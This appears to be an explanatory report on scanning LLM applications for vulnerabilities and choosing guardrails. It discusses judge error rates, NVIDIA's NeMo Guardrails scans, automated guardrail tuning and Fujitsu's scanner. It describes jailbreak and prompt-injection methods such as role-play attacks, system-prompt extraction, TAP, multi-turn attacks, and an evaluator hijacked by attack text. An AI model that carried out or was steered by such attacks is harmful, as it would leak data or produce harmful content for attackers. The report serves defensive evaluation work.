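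S = (R − F) ÷ (T − F) = (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978. In practice nobody knows T and F exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled.

The correction works badly when the evaluator is barely better than guessing, because T − F is then close to zero. If T were 30% and F were 25%, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would move the corrected rate by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can widen sharply in these cases. Even with a better evaluator, errors in the estimates can produce an impossible answer. If the shop's reported rate were 8% and F were 10%, the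 corrected rate would be negative.

These errors also obscure the effect of a guardrail. If a new filter halves the assistant's true attack success rate from 10% to 5%, and T and F stay the same, the reported rate falls only from 16% to 13%. A filter that stopped every attack would still leave a reported rate of 10%, all of it false alarms. T and F may also change, because a guardrail often replaces the model's own words with a standard refusal, which may be easier or harder for the evaluator to recognise.

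After correcting the rate, the developer knows that about 100 attacks succeeded, but her hit log still contains 90 false alarms and lacks 30 real weaknesses. Software that chooses a defence by comparing overall rates can use the corrected rate, but software that writes a rule for each finding needs the individual verdicts to be right.

### What a judge needs to know

A language model that evaluates replies is usually called an LLM judge. *LLM as a Judge*, a study by Trend Micro developers Burton, Shala and Das that the security company published in August 2025, reports that judges do well when the reply contains everything needed for a verdict, such as whether a piece of code is malicious. Judges do worse when the verdict depends on outside facts.

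In one test, a target recommended installing a Python package called mlj. A machine-learning framework with that name exists, but it's written in Julia and isn't on PyPI. GPT-4, the judge, didn't flag the hallucination. Like the target, it relied on training data that might be incomplete or months out of date. Burton and colleagues then had a language model extract the package names and a program look them up in the repositories. This found the invented packages but, like garak's package detector, couldn't identify malicious ones already registered there.

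In another test, the target revealed its system prompt. GPT-4o missed the leak because it didn't have the original prompt to compare with the reply. After the developers gave it the original, it detected the leak even though the wording differed.

A judge can also be attacked, since it reads whatever the target writes. In one trial, the target's reply repeated the text of a role-play attack, and the judge began playing the role instead of giving a verdict. Burton and colleagues therefore check the judge's output with a guardrail. They do not filter the replies before judging, because the filter would remove the successful attacks that the judge must count.

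They also compared several models' judgments with human labels on more than 800 attacks and responses, and found that most models performed about equally well. Trend Micro's *大規模言語モデルに対するセキュリティスキャン*, the Japanese version of the study, lists four risks in this dataset: malicious code, disclosure of sensitive information, system prompt leaks and identification of the underlying model. The list doesn't include hallucinated packages, which the judge had plainly failed to handle, so the comparison provides little evidence about that weakness.

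Burton and colleagues concluded that Trend Micro's own model, Primus-Labor-70B, offered the best balance of accuracy and cost. A smaller model they trained on over 1,000 labelled responses was about as accurate as GPT-4 on a separate test set. Trend Micro has a commercial interest too. In December 2025 it introduced a scanner for language models, which it described as a tool for finding gaps in customers' security (Trend Micro, 2025).

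### Judges compared with people

A judge can also misclassify a reply that contains all the evidence. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. One judge was a classifier trained for HarmBench, and the other three were small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. By majority vote, the human labellers rated about 270 of the responses harmful, so the true attack success rate was 45%. The last column below is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

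| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a claim that half the attacks worked or that almost none did. A developer who used the smallest judge would conclude that her assistant was safe. Few of the successful attacks in her report would be false alarms, so reviewing them would give her no reason to doubt the result. Gao also found that adding harmless text around a harmful reply often changed the verdicts of all three general-purpose judges.

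The low recall may be partly because Gao's study didn't tune the judges' instructions, and larger models might do better. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successful attacks the judge missed. In the garden shop example, it would turn 16% into 7%, which is closer to the true 10% but too low.

The HarmBench classifier did well in this test but much worse on another set of responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. They tested four specialised judges, including the same classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges' accuracy was mostly only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On replies to unmodified harmful requests,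 the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another.

Those figures overstate how often judges fail in an ordinary scan. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. People agreed with that judge on only 22% of these replies. The test shows that judges struggle with replies that another judge has flagged, usually wrongly. These replies still matter because a scanner includes flagged replies in its report.

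An attack that makes many attempts can score higher because of such errors without being more dangerous. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 independent harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which a study that counts success per goal would record as a success. One of the attacks in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 altered versions of each request. In an example from the paper, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision.

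Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed with each other but not with the human labels, presumably because the judges shared the same weaknesses.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts a test of one jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. If each judge were better than guessing and had the same T and F for both models, only chance could reverse the order. At least one judge probably treated the two models' styles of answering differently. The same could happen when software compares two guardrails that word their refusals differently.

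### Whether newer evaluators have closed the gap

Newer evaluators have reduced the errors for some types of attack but have not eliminated them. The most direct evidence is *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by Fujitsu's researchers. It ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It then compared how garak's default evaluators, most of them rule-based, and a judge based on the language model Grok 4.1 scored the same replies.

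The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. They disagreed on 1.3% of replies for garak's Continuation attack, but on 97% for Misleading, one of the two probes behind the 26.4% error figure from 2024. These disagreements don't show which evaluator was right. The Grok judge used one general definition of success for every category, while garak's detectors often look for something specific, so the two may sometimes have been measuring different things.

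Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference for the unstable categories. Replacing the default evaluators with the new judge raised accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-5.2, from 72% to 89%. The team checked GPT-5.2's verdicts against a set of human labels. The remaining errors could still distort the measured attack success rate. If the judge were wrong about 11% of successful attacks and 11% of failed ones, a true rate of 10% would be measured as about 19%. The team estimates that reported rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator.

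*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (October 2026) similarly found that the success reported in published research can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the single verdict with several simpler tasks for a language model. This method deliberately accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the paper tests it only on small models and single replies. That tradeoff may suit a developer who wants to compare attacks fairly, but it may not suit one who needs to find every leak.

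Because the errors are concentrated in particular categories, Erez and colleagues recommend replacing evaluators only where the gain justifies the cost. The garden shop's developer could keep a cheap string search for her code name and pay for a language-model judge on role-play attacks. Brokman and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule in 2024. Under their rule, a scanner could claim to detect a type of vulnerability only if its evaluator reached a minimum accuracy on that type, no matter how many prompts of that type the scanner sent.

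## NeMo Guardrails: choosing a defence by repeating the scan

Even with imperfect evaluators, a developer can compare defences by repeating the same scan under different guardrails. NVIDIA tried this in *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, part of the documentation for its open-source NeMo Guardrails toolkit. It used garak to scan a sample chat application called the ABC bot in four configurations.

Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) uses "rail" to mean any function that returns a yes or no decision about a piece of text. A guardrail configuration is a set of files that determines how and when the rails run. A developer can change the defence between scans just by swapping the files.

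### What each layer does to a request

Suppose a user asks the ABC bot to play a character who ignores company rules. With no protection, the model receives the message and answers it.

The second configuration adds general instructions to the prompt, but no separate program checks whether the model follows them.

The third configuration adds dialogue rails to refuse unwanted topics. Developers write these rails in Colang, NVIDIA's language for scripting conversations. According to NVIDIA, the toolkit converts the message into a canonical form, matches it to a guardrail (or generates one), plans the bot's next action and produces the reply. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the toolkit plans the action by finding the scripted conversations most similar to the current one and giving them to the model as examples. The model then generates the action. If the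 role-play request resembles an example of an unwanted topic, that action is a refusal, so the defence depends heavily on the similarity search.

The fourth configuration adds moderation rails, which NVIDIA also calls self-checking. A language model checks the user's message before the bot acts on it and the bot's answer before the user sees it. These checks can catch attacks that the dialogue rails misclassify, but the extra model calls take time and cost money.

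### The 2023 results

The ABC bot ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Two of the raw reports, both titled NVIDIA's *garak run*, have start times on 12 December 2023. The table gives the protection rate, which is the share of replies that passed garak's detectors, so higher is better.

| Attack category | No protection | General instructions | Plus dialogue rails | Plus self-checking |
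|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a slur | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Role-play jailbreaks (DAN) | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Encoded instructions | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Assorted prompt tricks ("goodside") | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Test strings for virus and spam filters | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Reproducing training text | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Mixed offensive or harmful content | 85.0% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 94.4% |
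| Malware requests | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Package hallucination | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompts that invite toxic text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions that invite false answers | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unweighted average of the twelve categories rose from 65% with no protection to 82% with instructions, 91% with dialogue rails and 93% with self-checking. Most of the improvement came from instructions and dialogue rails, which are cheaper to run. Self-checking added less than two points to the average but raised four categories to 100%.

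Some layers lowered a score. General instructions, for example, reduced protection against slur completion from 92.8% to 69.5%. Garak averaged the results of two detectors for this attack. In the raw report, the detector for completed slurs recorded no failures, while a broader search for slurs flagged 61% of the replies. Whether the instructions made the bot worse therefore depends on which detector a reader trusts.

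Protection against role-play jailbreaks fell from 61.3% to 52.7% with self-checking, but the drop could be due to chance. The category has 15 probes, and the raw reports suggest that each sent one prompt and collected five replies. Two detectors judged most of these replies, so the drop amounts to about 13 verdicts out of 150.

The largest fall in pass rate was on garak's "glitch" probe, which is missing from NVIDIA's summary table. The probe uses odd strings that some models process abnormally. The pass rate fell from 43.6% with general instructions to 4.8% after NVIDIA added dialogue rails. One likely explanation is that the probe asks the bot to repeat the strings and counts a missing string as a failure, so a bot that refuses to leave its topic would fail without doing anything dangerous.

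Category averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Dialogue rails raised the score on one sexual-content probe from 40% to 100% but lowered it on a related probe from 53.3% to 0%. The "goodside" score doubled almost entirely because of one probe, which uses a threat to make the model answer in a particular data format.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether the guardrails block legitimate requests. This matters because some detectors count any refusal as a pass. The malware detector looks for code in the reply, so a bot that never wrote code would score 100%. On some of the questions that invite false answers, the detector apparently flags replies that start with "yes", so refusing to discuss the question also passes. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured both attack detection and false blocks. It found that NeMo-style guardrails using Vicuna-13B,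 an open model, detected attacks better than the model alone but also blocked more legitimate requests.

### A rerun in 2026

NVIDIA ran a new scan with garak 0.14.0 on a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, according to a preview of an updated documentation page. The proposed update was still open in March 2026, and NVIDIA's main documentation still showed the 2023 scores in June.

With all the layers in place, the bot scored 100% in 14 of 16 categories. It scored 47% on a test of restricted topics and 11% against TAP, an attack method in which one language model repeatedly refines prompts against another. The unprotected bot scored 0% against TAP, so the full set of guardrails barely helped against that attack.

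These figures are not comparable with those from 2023, because NVIDIA replaced the average with the lower quartile, the value below which a quarter of the scores fall. A category can therefore score 100% even if the bot fails one of its probes every time. If the bot passes seven of eight probes perfectly but always fails the eighth, the average is 87.5% and the lower quartile is 100%.

The column for general instructions is also suspicious. In 12 of the 16 categories, the bot scored worse with instructions than with no protection, and against prompt injection its score fell from 100% to 10%. Instructions can make a bot less safe, but a drop this large, followed by an almost complete recovery with dialogue rails, is hard to explain. If the first two columns were swapped, instructions would improve the score in those 12 categories, so NVIDIA may have mislabelled the columns. If so, the instructions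 produced most of the improvement and the dialogue rails added almost nothing. Until NVIDIA has checked the preview, it is not a reliable basis for choosing between these layers.

### How a program could choose

In both experiments, people made the choices. NVIDIA's developers wrote the four configurations and decided the order of the layers, and Garak only measured the results.

A program could take over the last step. Let *c* stand for one of the available configurations. The program would solve this problem:

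minimise attack success rate(*c*)

subject to: false block rate(*c*) ≤ *b*, added delay(*c*) ≤ *d*, cost(*c*) ≤ *k*

The developer sets the limits *b*, *d* and *k* before the scan. The program discards every configuration that exceeds a limit, then takes the one with the lowest attack success rate among those that remain. Suppose the garden shop's developer will accept a false block rate of 4%, an added delay of one second and a cost of $3 per 1,000 requests. Her invented results are:

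| Configuration | Attack success rate | False block rate | Added delay | Cost per 1,000 requests | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instructions only | 20% | 1% | 0.0 s | $0.10 | Yes |
| B: A plus a small input classifier | 11% | 2% | 0.1 s | $0.30 | Yes |
| C: B plus dialogue rails | 6% | 3% | 0.8 s | $2.00 | Yes |
| D: C with a stricter classifier threshold | 2% | 12% | 0.8 s | $2.00 | No |
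| E: C plus self-checking | 4% | 4% | 1.9 s | $4.50 | No |

D has the lowest attack success rate, but the program chooses C. If the shop receives 5,000 genuine questions and 50 attacks a day, C refuses 150 customers and lets three attacks succeed. D refuses 600 customers and lets one attack succeed, so it turns away 450 more customers a day to stop two more attacks. That might be worthwhile if a successful attack exposed customers' addresses, but not if it only made the assistant swear. The program can't make this judgement because the limits it is given already include it.

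The same trade-off appears in a real system for controlling the actions of AI agents. *Parallax* (2026) reports that its strictest configuration stopped every attack in its tests but had a false block rate of 36%. The default configuration stopped 98.9% of attacks, missing three, and blocked no legitimate actions. The developers tested their own system, but the results show that stopping the last few attacks can mean blocking many legitimate actions.

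A single attack success rate also gives every failure the same weight. A developer who cares most about role-play jailbreaks might reject the fourth ABC bot configuration despite its better average. She could add a separate limit for each serious category, as long as the scan contains enough prompts to measure each one. Small samples also make the false block rate uncertain. If C wrongly refused 3 of 100 test questions, its actual rate could be nearly 8%, twice her limit. A program can allow for this by comparing the highest plausible rate with the limit.

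*JANUS* (2026) applies a stricter version of this method to conventional web applications. It defends against attacks on deserialisation, the step in which a program rebuilds objects from received data. A configuration must stop every attack in an archive of verified exploits, keep enough ordinary workflows working and stay within a delay limit. The search alternates between revising the defence and looking for ways around it, and adds each new bypass to the archive. If no configuration meets the conditions within the budget, *JANUS* records a failure instead of accepting the least bad option.

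Requiring zero successful attacks makes sense when each exploit has a consequence that software can verify. It suits a language-model scan less well because the target's replies vary and the evaluator makes mistakes. One false alarm could disqualify a good defence.

### Why the winning score is too good

The program chooses C partly because C is good and partly, perhaps, because C was lucky. Suppose five configurations each truly let through 10% of attacks, and the developer measures each one independently on 100 prompts. The measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of

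√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points.

The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The best-looking configuration will therefore show about 10 − 1.16 × 3 = 6.5% (an exact binomial calculation gives 6.6%). The developer appears to have cut successful attacks by a third, although all five configurations are equally good.

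The effect is larger with more candidates and fewer prompts. With 48 equally good configurations and 50 prompts each, the lowest measured rate would average about 2%. Developers usually send the same prompts to every configuration, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Held-out attacks correct this error because they played no part in the choice. If the developer tests the winner on 100 new prompts, its expected score is 10%, since the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over. The new measurement is still imprecise, as 10 successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. She must also settle on the configuration before this test. If she dislikes the result and tests another configuration on the same attacks, those attacks have become part of the selection. *JANUS* freezes the final configuration before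 testing it on excluded attacks.

A larger scan also reduces the role of luck. With 10,000 prompts per configuration, the best of the five would show about 9.65%. But a larger scan still doesn't measure attack types it leaves out. Suppose all 10,000 prompts are role-play attacks, and the chosen configuration lets through 10% of those but 60% of encoded attacks. If real attackers use the two types equally often, the true rate is 35%. More role-play prompts would only make the 10% estimate more precise. Held-out prompts have the same gap unless they include attack types missing from the scan.

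### A program that searched 48 configurations

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) describes a small experiment that automated the choice of guardrails for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Abdulkadir wrote four safety instructions that a program could switch on or off individually, and combined them with three settings of a harmfulness classifier, giving 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations.

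Abdulkadir first tested all 48 on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. He then let Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next, search the same space. Optuna ran 24 trials with ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on the full sets. Instead of setting limits, he combined the measurements into a score, with lower values better:

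score = 0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmful replies to harmless prompts + 0.1 × delay

Optuna found configurations about as good as the best from the full search, in roughly an eighth of the time. Its 24 trials used a tenth as many prompts as the full search, or about a fifth counting the retests. The saving matters little for 48 configurations, but it could make a search of several thousand practical.

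The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the chosen guardrails work. The same classifier filtered the replies and judged the attacks, so the evaluation would tend to miss the same harmful replies as the filter, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. A possibly worse problem is that the evaluation may have counted refusals as successful jailbreaks. Under the "mild" setting, a standard refusal replaced any reply with a harm score of at least 50%, yet the measured jailbreak success rate was still around 90%. If the judge used the same 50% threshold, the successes it counted were these refusals. The classifier reads the prompt along with the reply, so a hostile prompt could have triggered it even when the reply was a refusal.

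The measure for harmless prompts counts replies that the classifier labels harmful instead of measuring the false block rate, so a configuration that politely refused every question could score very well. Attacks also make up 80% of the score, which compounds the problem. Abdulkadir suggests that a real deployment should treat these measures as separate objectives or set limits on them. The study had no held-out attack types. It shows that software can search guardrail settings efficiently, but a flawed score can lead the search to poor settings.

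### Protection, false blocks and delay measured together

In *SoK*, a broader university study, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 versions of nine published guardrails against nine kinds of jailbreak. For each version, they measured attack success, false blocks, delay, extra graphics memory and the share of attacks that the guardrail passed as safe. Most of their published results use Llama 3 8B as the target and GPT-4o as the judge.

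Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded on average. The table shows five of the 13 guardrails. Wang and colleagues rescaled each measure so that the best guardrail scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The overall score here is the average of their five rescaled measures, two of which the table omits.

| Guardrail | Average attack success rate | Delay score | Memory score | False block score | Overall score |
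|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, checking outputs | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 16.0% | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GuardReasoner, checking inputs | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before each verdict, stopped the most attacks but came last of the 13 overall because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first although it classified 60% of the attacks as safe. Llama 3 often refused those attacks itself, which kept the success rate down, so Prompt Guard could score much worse in front of a less cautious model. A developer with spare hardware and patient users might reasonably choose GuardReasoner. Setting explicit limits would let developers act on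 such preferences, which an equal-weight average ignores.

Some guardrails blocked many harmless prompts. SelfDefend's direct version, which asks a language model whether a request is harmful, flagged 22.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts that looked suspicious. The same guard model was slower when it checked outputs than when it checked inputs, because it had to wait for the target to finish answering. An input check could even save time during an attack by stopping the target from answering.

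On average, attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail. SmoothLLM alters characters in several copies of a prompt and compares the replies, a method designed to disrupt attacks that rely on an exact string. It reduced the success rate of one such attack, GCG, from 13% to 2%. But the success rate of ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns, rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. That one result accounts for the whole increase in the average. A program that scanned only with GCG would have ranked SmoothLLM joint third of the 13.

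None of the 13 defences would have satisfied a developer worried about persistent attackers. X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan an attack and adapt it over a conversation, succeeded at least 91% of the time against 11 of them. GradientCuff did best, but the attack still succeeded against it 64% of the time, so better selection would not have solved the problem.

The best defence may also depend on the model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried four simple defences on two open models. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering it cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the average time per request rose from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. A standing reminder to refuse harmful requests reduced the rate to 5% on Llama and 10% on Mistral,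 with no clear delay.

These results are provisional. Each rate comes from 20 attack prompts, so the increase on Mistral was only two more successful attacks. The evaluator used a list of refusal phrases that missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes, and in the wider study it counted at least 80 of them as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure false blocks for the reminder, which had the best protection scores. The other three defences blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but a sample that small is consistent with false block rates as high as 26%. Still, the difference between the two models is a reason to repeat the scan, including the harmless questions, whenever the model behind an application changes.

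## Fujitsu's scanner and guardrails: rules generated from scan results

Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, has built a system that writes guard rules from a scan's findings, whereas in NVIDIA's experiment people wrote the guardrails and the scan only compared them. Fujitsu announced the system in December 2024 as two connected tools, an LLM vulnerability scanner and a set of LLM guardrails (Fujitsu, 2024). The company has explained how the parts work together but has said little about what the rules look like or how well they work.

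### From a finding to a guard rule

The clearest outline comes from Kojima (2025), in *生成AI時代の新たなリスクに対応する“AIトラストとセキュリティ”技術*, a slide presentation by one of Fujitsu's research directors. Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), an interview with four of its researchers, adds some detail. Together they describe these steps:

1. The developer selects a target, which can be a well-known model such as GPT-4o or one that her own company built.
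2. Two AI agents, the attack agent and the test agent, scan the target.
3. The scanner produces a report that includes attack success rates and severity.
4. A defence agent generates guard rules from the report.
5. The guardrail applies the rules to live traffic.

Fujitsu doesn't explain how the first two agents divide the work. Their names suggest that one supplies the attacks and the other judges the replies.

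Suppose the scan finds that the garden shop's assistant reveals its code name to customers who claim to be administrators running a security test. The defence agent would write a rule against such messages, and the guardrail would reject them before they reached the model. Fujitsu describes guard rules that detect and reject malicious prompts, so the guardrail filters at least the input. Fujitsu (2026) also mentions suppressing inappropriate outputs, which suggests that the newer version checks replies too.

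Kojima stresses that the rules work from outside the model, so a developer can use them with a model whose weights can't be changed and can delete a bad rule without retraining anything. But the model stays as vulnerable as before, so an attack that gets past the rules still works.

Fujitsu uses the same three agent names for a different technology, which protects ordinary computer networks. In that technology, the test agent builds a "cyber twin", a virtual copy of the network, and tests both the attack and the proposed defences on it. An administrator then chooses which defence to apply. Fujitsu doesn't describe a similar trial for guard rules, which the guardrail applies automatically. This is worrying because a rule that is too broad starts refusing customers as soon as it goes live.

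### Adaptive prompting

According to Fujitsu, the scanner uses "adaptive prompting" to select the best attack prompt based on the target's last response. For example, if the shop's assistant refuses a direct request for the code name, the scanner might switch to role-play.

The researchers say in Fujitsu's interview that the scanner applies predefined attack scenarios. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it picks each attack from a prepared collection, whereas PyRIT's attacker model writes new messages during the conversation. Picking from a collection probably takes less compute and is easier to repeat, but the scanner can't try an approach that isn't in the collection.

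Adaptive prompting also makes it harder to measure a guardrail's effect. The guardrail changes the target's replies, so the scanner chooses different attacks in the second scan. If the attack success rate falls from 15% to 5%, part of the drop may come from the different prompts. The developer could replay the prompts from the first scan to measure the effect of the new rules, then run another adaptive scan to look for ways around them.

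### Explanations for non-specialists

The scanner uses generative AI to explain the weaknesses it finds to people without security training. For example, the shop's developer might read that customers can get the code name by posing as staff, instead of seeing only a transcript. This would help her decide whether the finding matters. But if the evaluator has raised a false alarm, the explanation will describe a weakness that doesn't exist, and these readers are unlikely to notice.

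Even a correct verdict can leave it unclear whether anything needs fixing. Omer Hofman, one of the researchers in Fujitsu's interview, describes a prompt that asks the model to play a grandmother who reads out British names to help the user fall asleep. The model answers with names such as Arthur and Beatrice. Hofman accepts that this example poses no direct threat but counts it as a vulnerability because similar techniques could extract confidential information. The test shows only that the model will play a grandmother. As with the pirate role-play, a guard rule written from this finding could easily be too broad or too narrow.

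### From trial to enterprise platform

Fujitsu developed the scanner and guardrails with Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. Oren Rachmil, another of the interviewed researchers, says the partners created several ways of identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of generative AI. One is role-based access control, which limits the information each user can get based on their job. A delivery driver could ask the shop's assistant for a customer's address but not for a colleague's salary. Rachmil says several of these inventions are going into deployable products, but he doesn't specify which ones the guardrail uses. The university helped build the technology, so its involvement isn't an independent evaluation.

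Fujitsu planned to start field trials with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in December 2024 and to offer the technology worldwide on a trial basis from March 2025. In July 2025, Hirotaka Kokubo, a third researcher, was still anticipating future customer trials to determine what functions and performance the wider security technology needed.

In January 2026, Fujitsu included the scanner, the guardrails and automatic rule generation in a platform that companies can run in their own data centres. The platform is built around Takane, a language model that Fujitsu developed with Cohere. In February, Fujitsu opened registration for trials of some features, such as adapting a model to a company's own data, and it planned to launch the platform officially in July 2026. The announcement presents automatic rule generation as a way for non-specialists to run AI safely, but gives no results from the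 earlier trials.

### What the vulnerability count measures

Fujitsu advertises the scanner by the number of vulnerabilities it covers. That number had more than doubled by Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure published that April, and had risen again by its March blog post, *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026).

| Date | Number | What Fujitsu says it is counting |
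|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 3,500 | Vulnerabilities |
| April 2025 | Over 7,700 | Vulnerabilities |
| July 2025 (slides) | Over 7,700 | Kinds of vulnerability, including Fujitsu's own methods |
| July 2025 (interview) | Over 7,000 | Malicious prompts, covering 25 attack types |
| January 2026 | Over 7,700 | Vulnerabilities, including types that Fujitsu defined |
| March 2026 | Over 9,000 | Known vulnerabilities |

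Not every page has kept up. Fujitsu's *Automating Security Operations with AI*, which has no date, still gives 3,500.

Fujitsu's figure of 7,700 vulnerabilities seems to be mostly a count of prompts, since it is close to the 7,000 prompts mentioned in the interview. TechRepublic, a technology news site, similarly describes 7,700 "attack vectors" across 25 attack types.

In conventional security, a vulnerability is a fault in a specific product. A prompt is a test that may find a fault in one target and none in another. Suppose 40 of the scanner's prompts ask the shop's assistant to play 40 different characters and reveal the code name. If all 40 succeed, the developer probably has one or a few weaknesses to fix rather than 40 separate ones.

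Fujitsu doesn't report whether the number of attack types grew along with the number of prompts. It could have doubled its collection by adding new techniques, or by paraphrasing and translating the attacks it already had, so the number of prompts is a poor guide to how many kinds of weakness the scanner can find. Fujitsu's product page, *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, says the scanner combines the company's own technology with open-source software. Open-source collections can be large; in the comparison of scanners by Fujitsu's researchers, garak alone supplied nearly 4,000 prompts.

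Related prompts also make a scan less precise than its size suggests. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household tend to give similar answers:

effective number of prompts = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of prompts, m is the number in each attack type, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results are within a type. Rho is 0 if prompts of the same type succeed or fail independently, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. If Fujitsu's 7,700 prompts were spread evenly over 25 types, m would be 308.

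| Similarity within each type (ρ) | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,700 |
| 0.05 | 471 |
| 0.2 | 123 |
| 1 | 25 |

Fujitsu has not published the results needed to calculate ρ, and its attack types probably differ in size. Still, even a modest ρ would mean that a scan with thousands of prompts estimates a target's general resistance about as precisely as a few hundred unrelated prompts would.

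### The DeepSeek R1 scan

In early 2025, Fujitsu scanned R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published its findings in two posts on its technical blog. TechRepublic lists the four comparison models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small and Google's Gemma 7B. Fujitsu reported attack success rates for four families of attack:

- data leakage
- generation of malicious code or content
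- filter evasion and exploitation of the model
- prompt injection and manipulation

The TechRepublic article ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration from Fujitsu. It is unclear whether Fujitsu paid for the article, but it reads more like marketing than independent reporting.

Kojima reports that, on average, R1 resisted prompt attacks well and was especially good at writing code without security flaws. But it had very weak safeguards against requests for malware and phishing emails, so Kojima warns that criminals could use R1 in cyberattacks.

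A low average can hide a weakness like this. Suppose a scan has 300 prompts that request malware or phishing emails and 7,400 others. If 80% of the first group and 5% of the second succeed, the overall attack success rate is (240 + 370) ÷ 7,700, or about 8%. Software that used only the overall rate might add no further protection, while the separate rates would indicate a need for a filter for malware and phishing requests.

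Other tests made R1 look much worse. ITPro reports that Cisco tried 50 random prompts from HarmBench, and all 50 succeeded. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, tested R1 with prompt injections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), 77% succeeded against R1 alone, and 55% still succeeded after the testers added predefined rules and markers around the data.

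These results are compatible with Fujitsu's because the tests measured different things. HarmBench's requests include cybercrime, where Fujitsu also found R1 weak, but Fujitsu's average included many other kinds of attack. The difference matters if software writes the defences. It would write rules against harmful requests in general from Cisco's results, and rules against injected instructions from WithSecure's. Neither set would necessarily cover the weaknesses the other test found.

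### The hypergraph defence

Fujitsu also tested a separate method of detecting attacks, which it calls a hypergraph defence. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of items, rather than only two as in an ordinary graph. Kojima explains that the defence extracts the essential structure and intent of a prompt and uses them to decide whether it is an attack. For the garden shop, a single link might join the customer, the pretended role of administrator and the request for the code name. An attacker can reword a message without changing this structure, so the method might catch variants that a list of phrases would miss.

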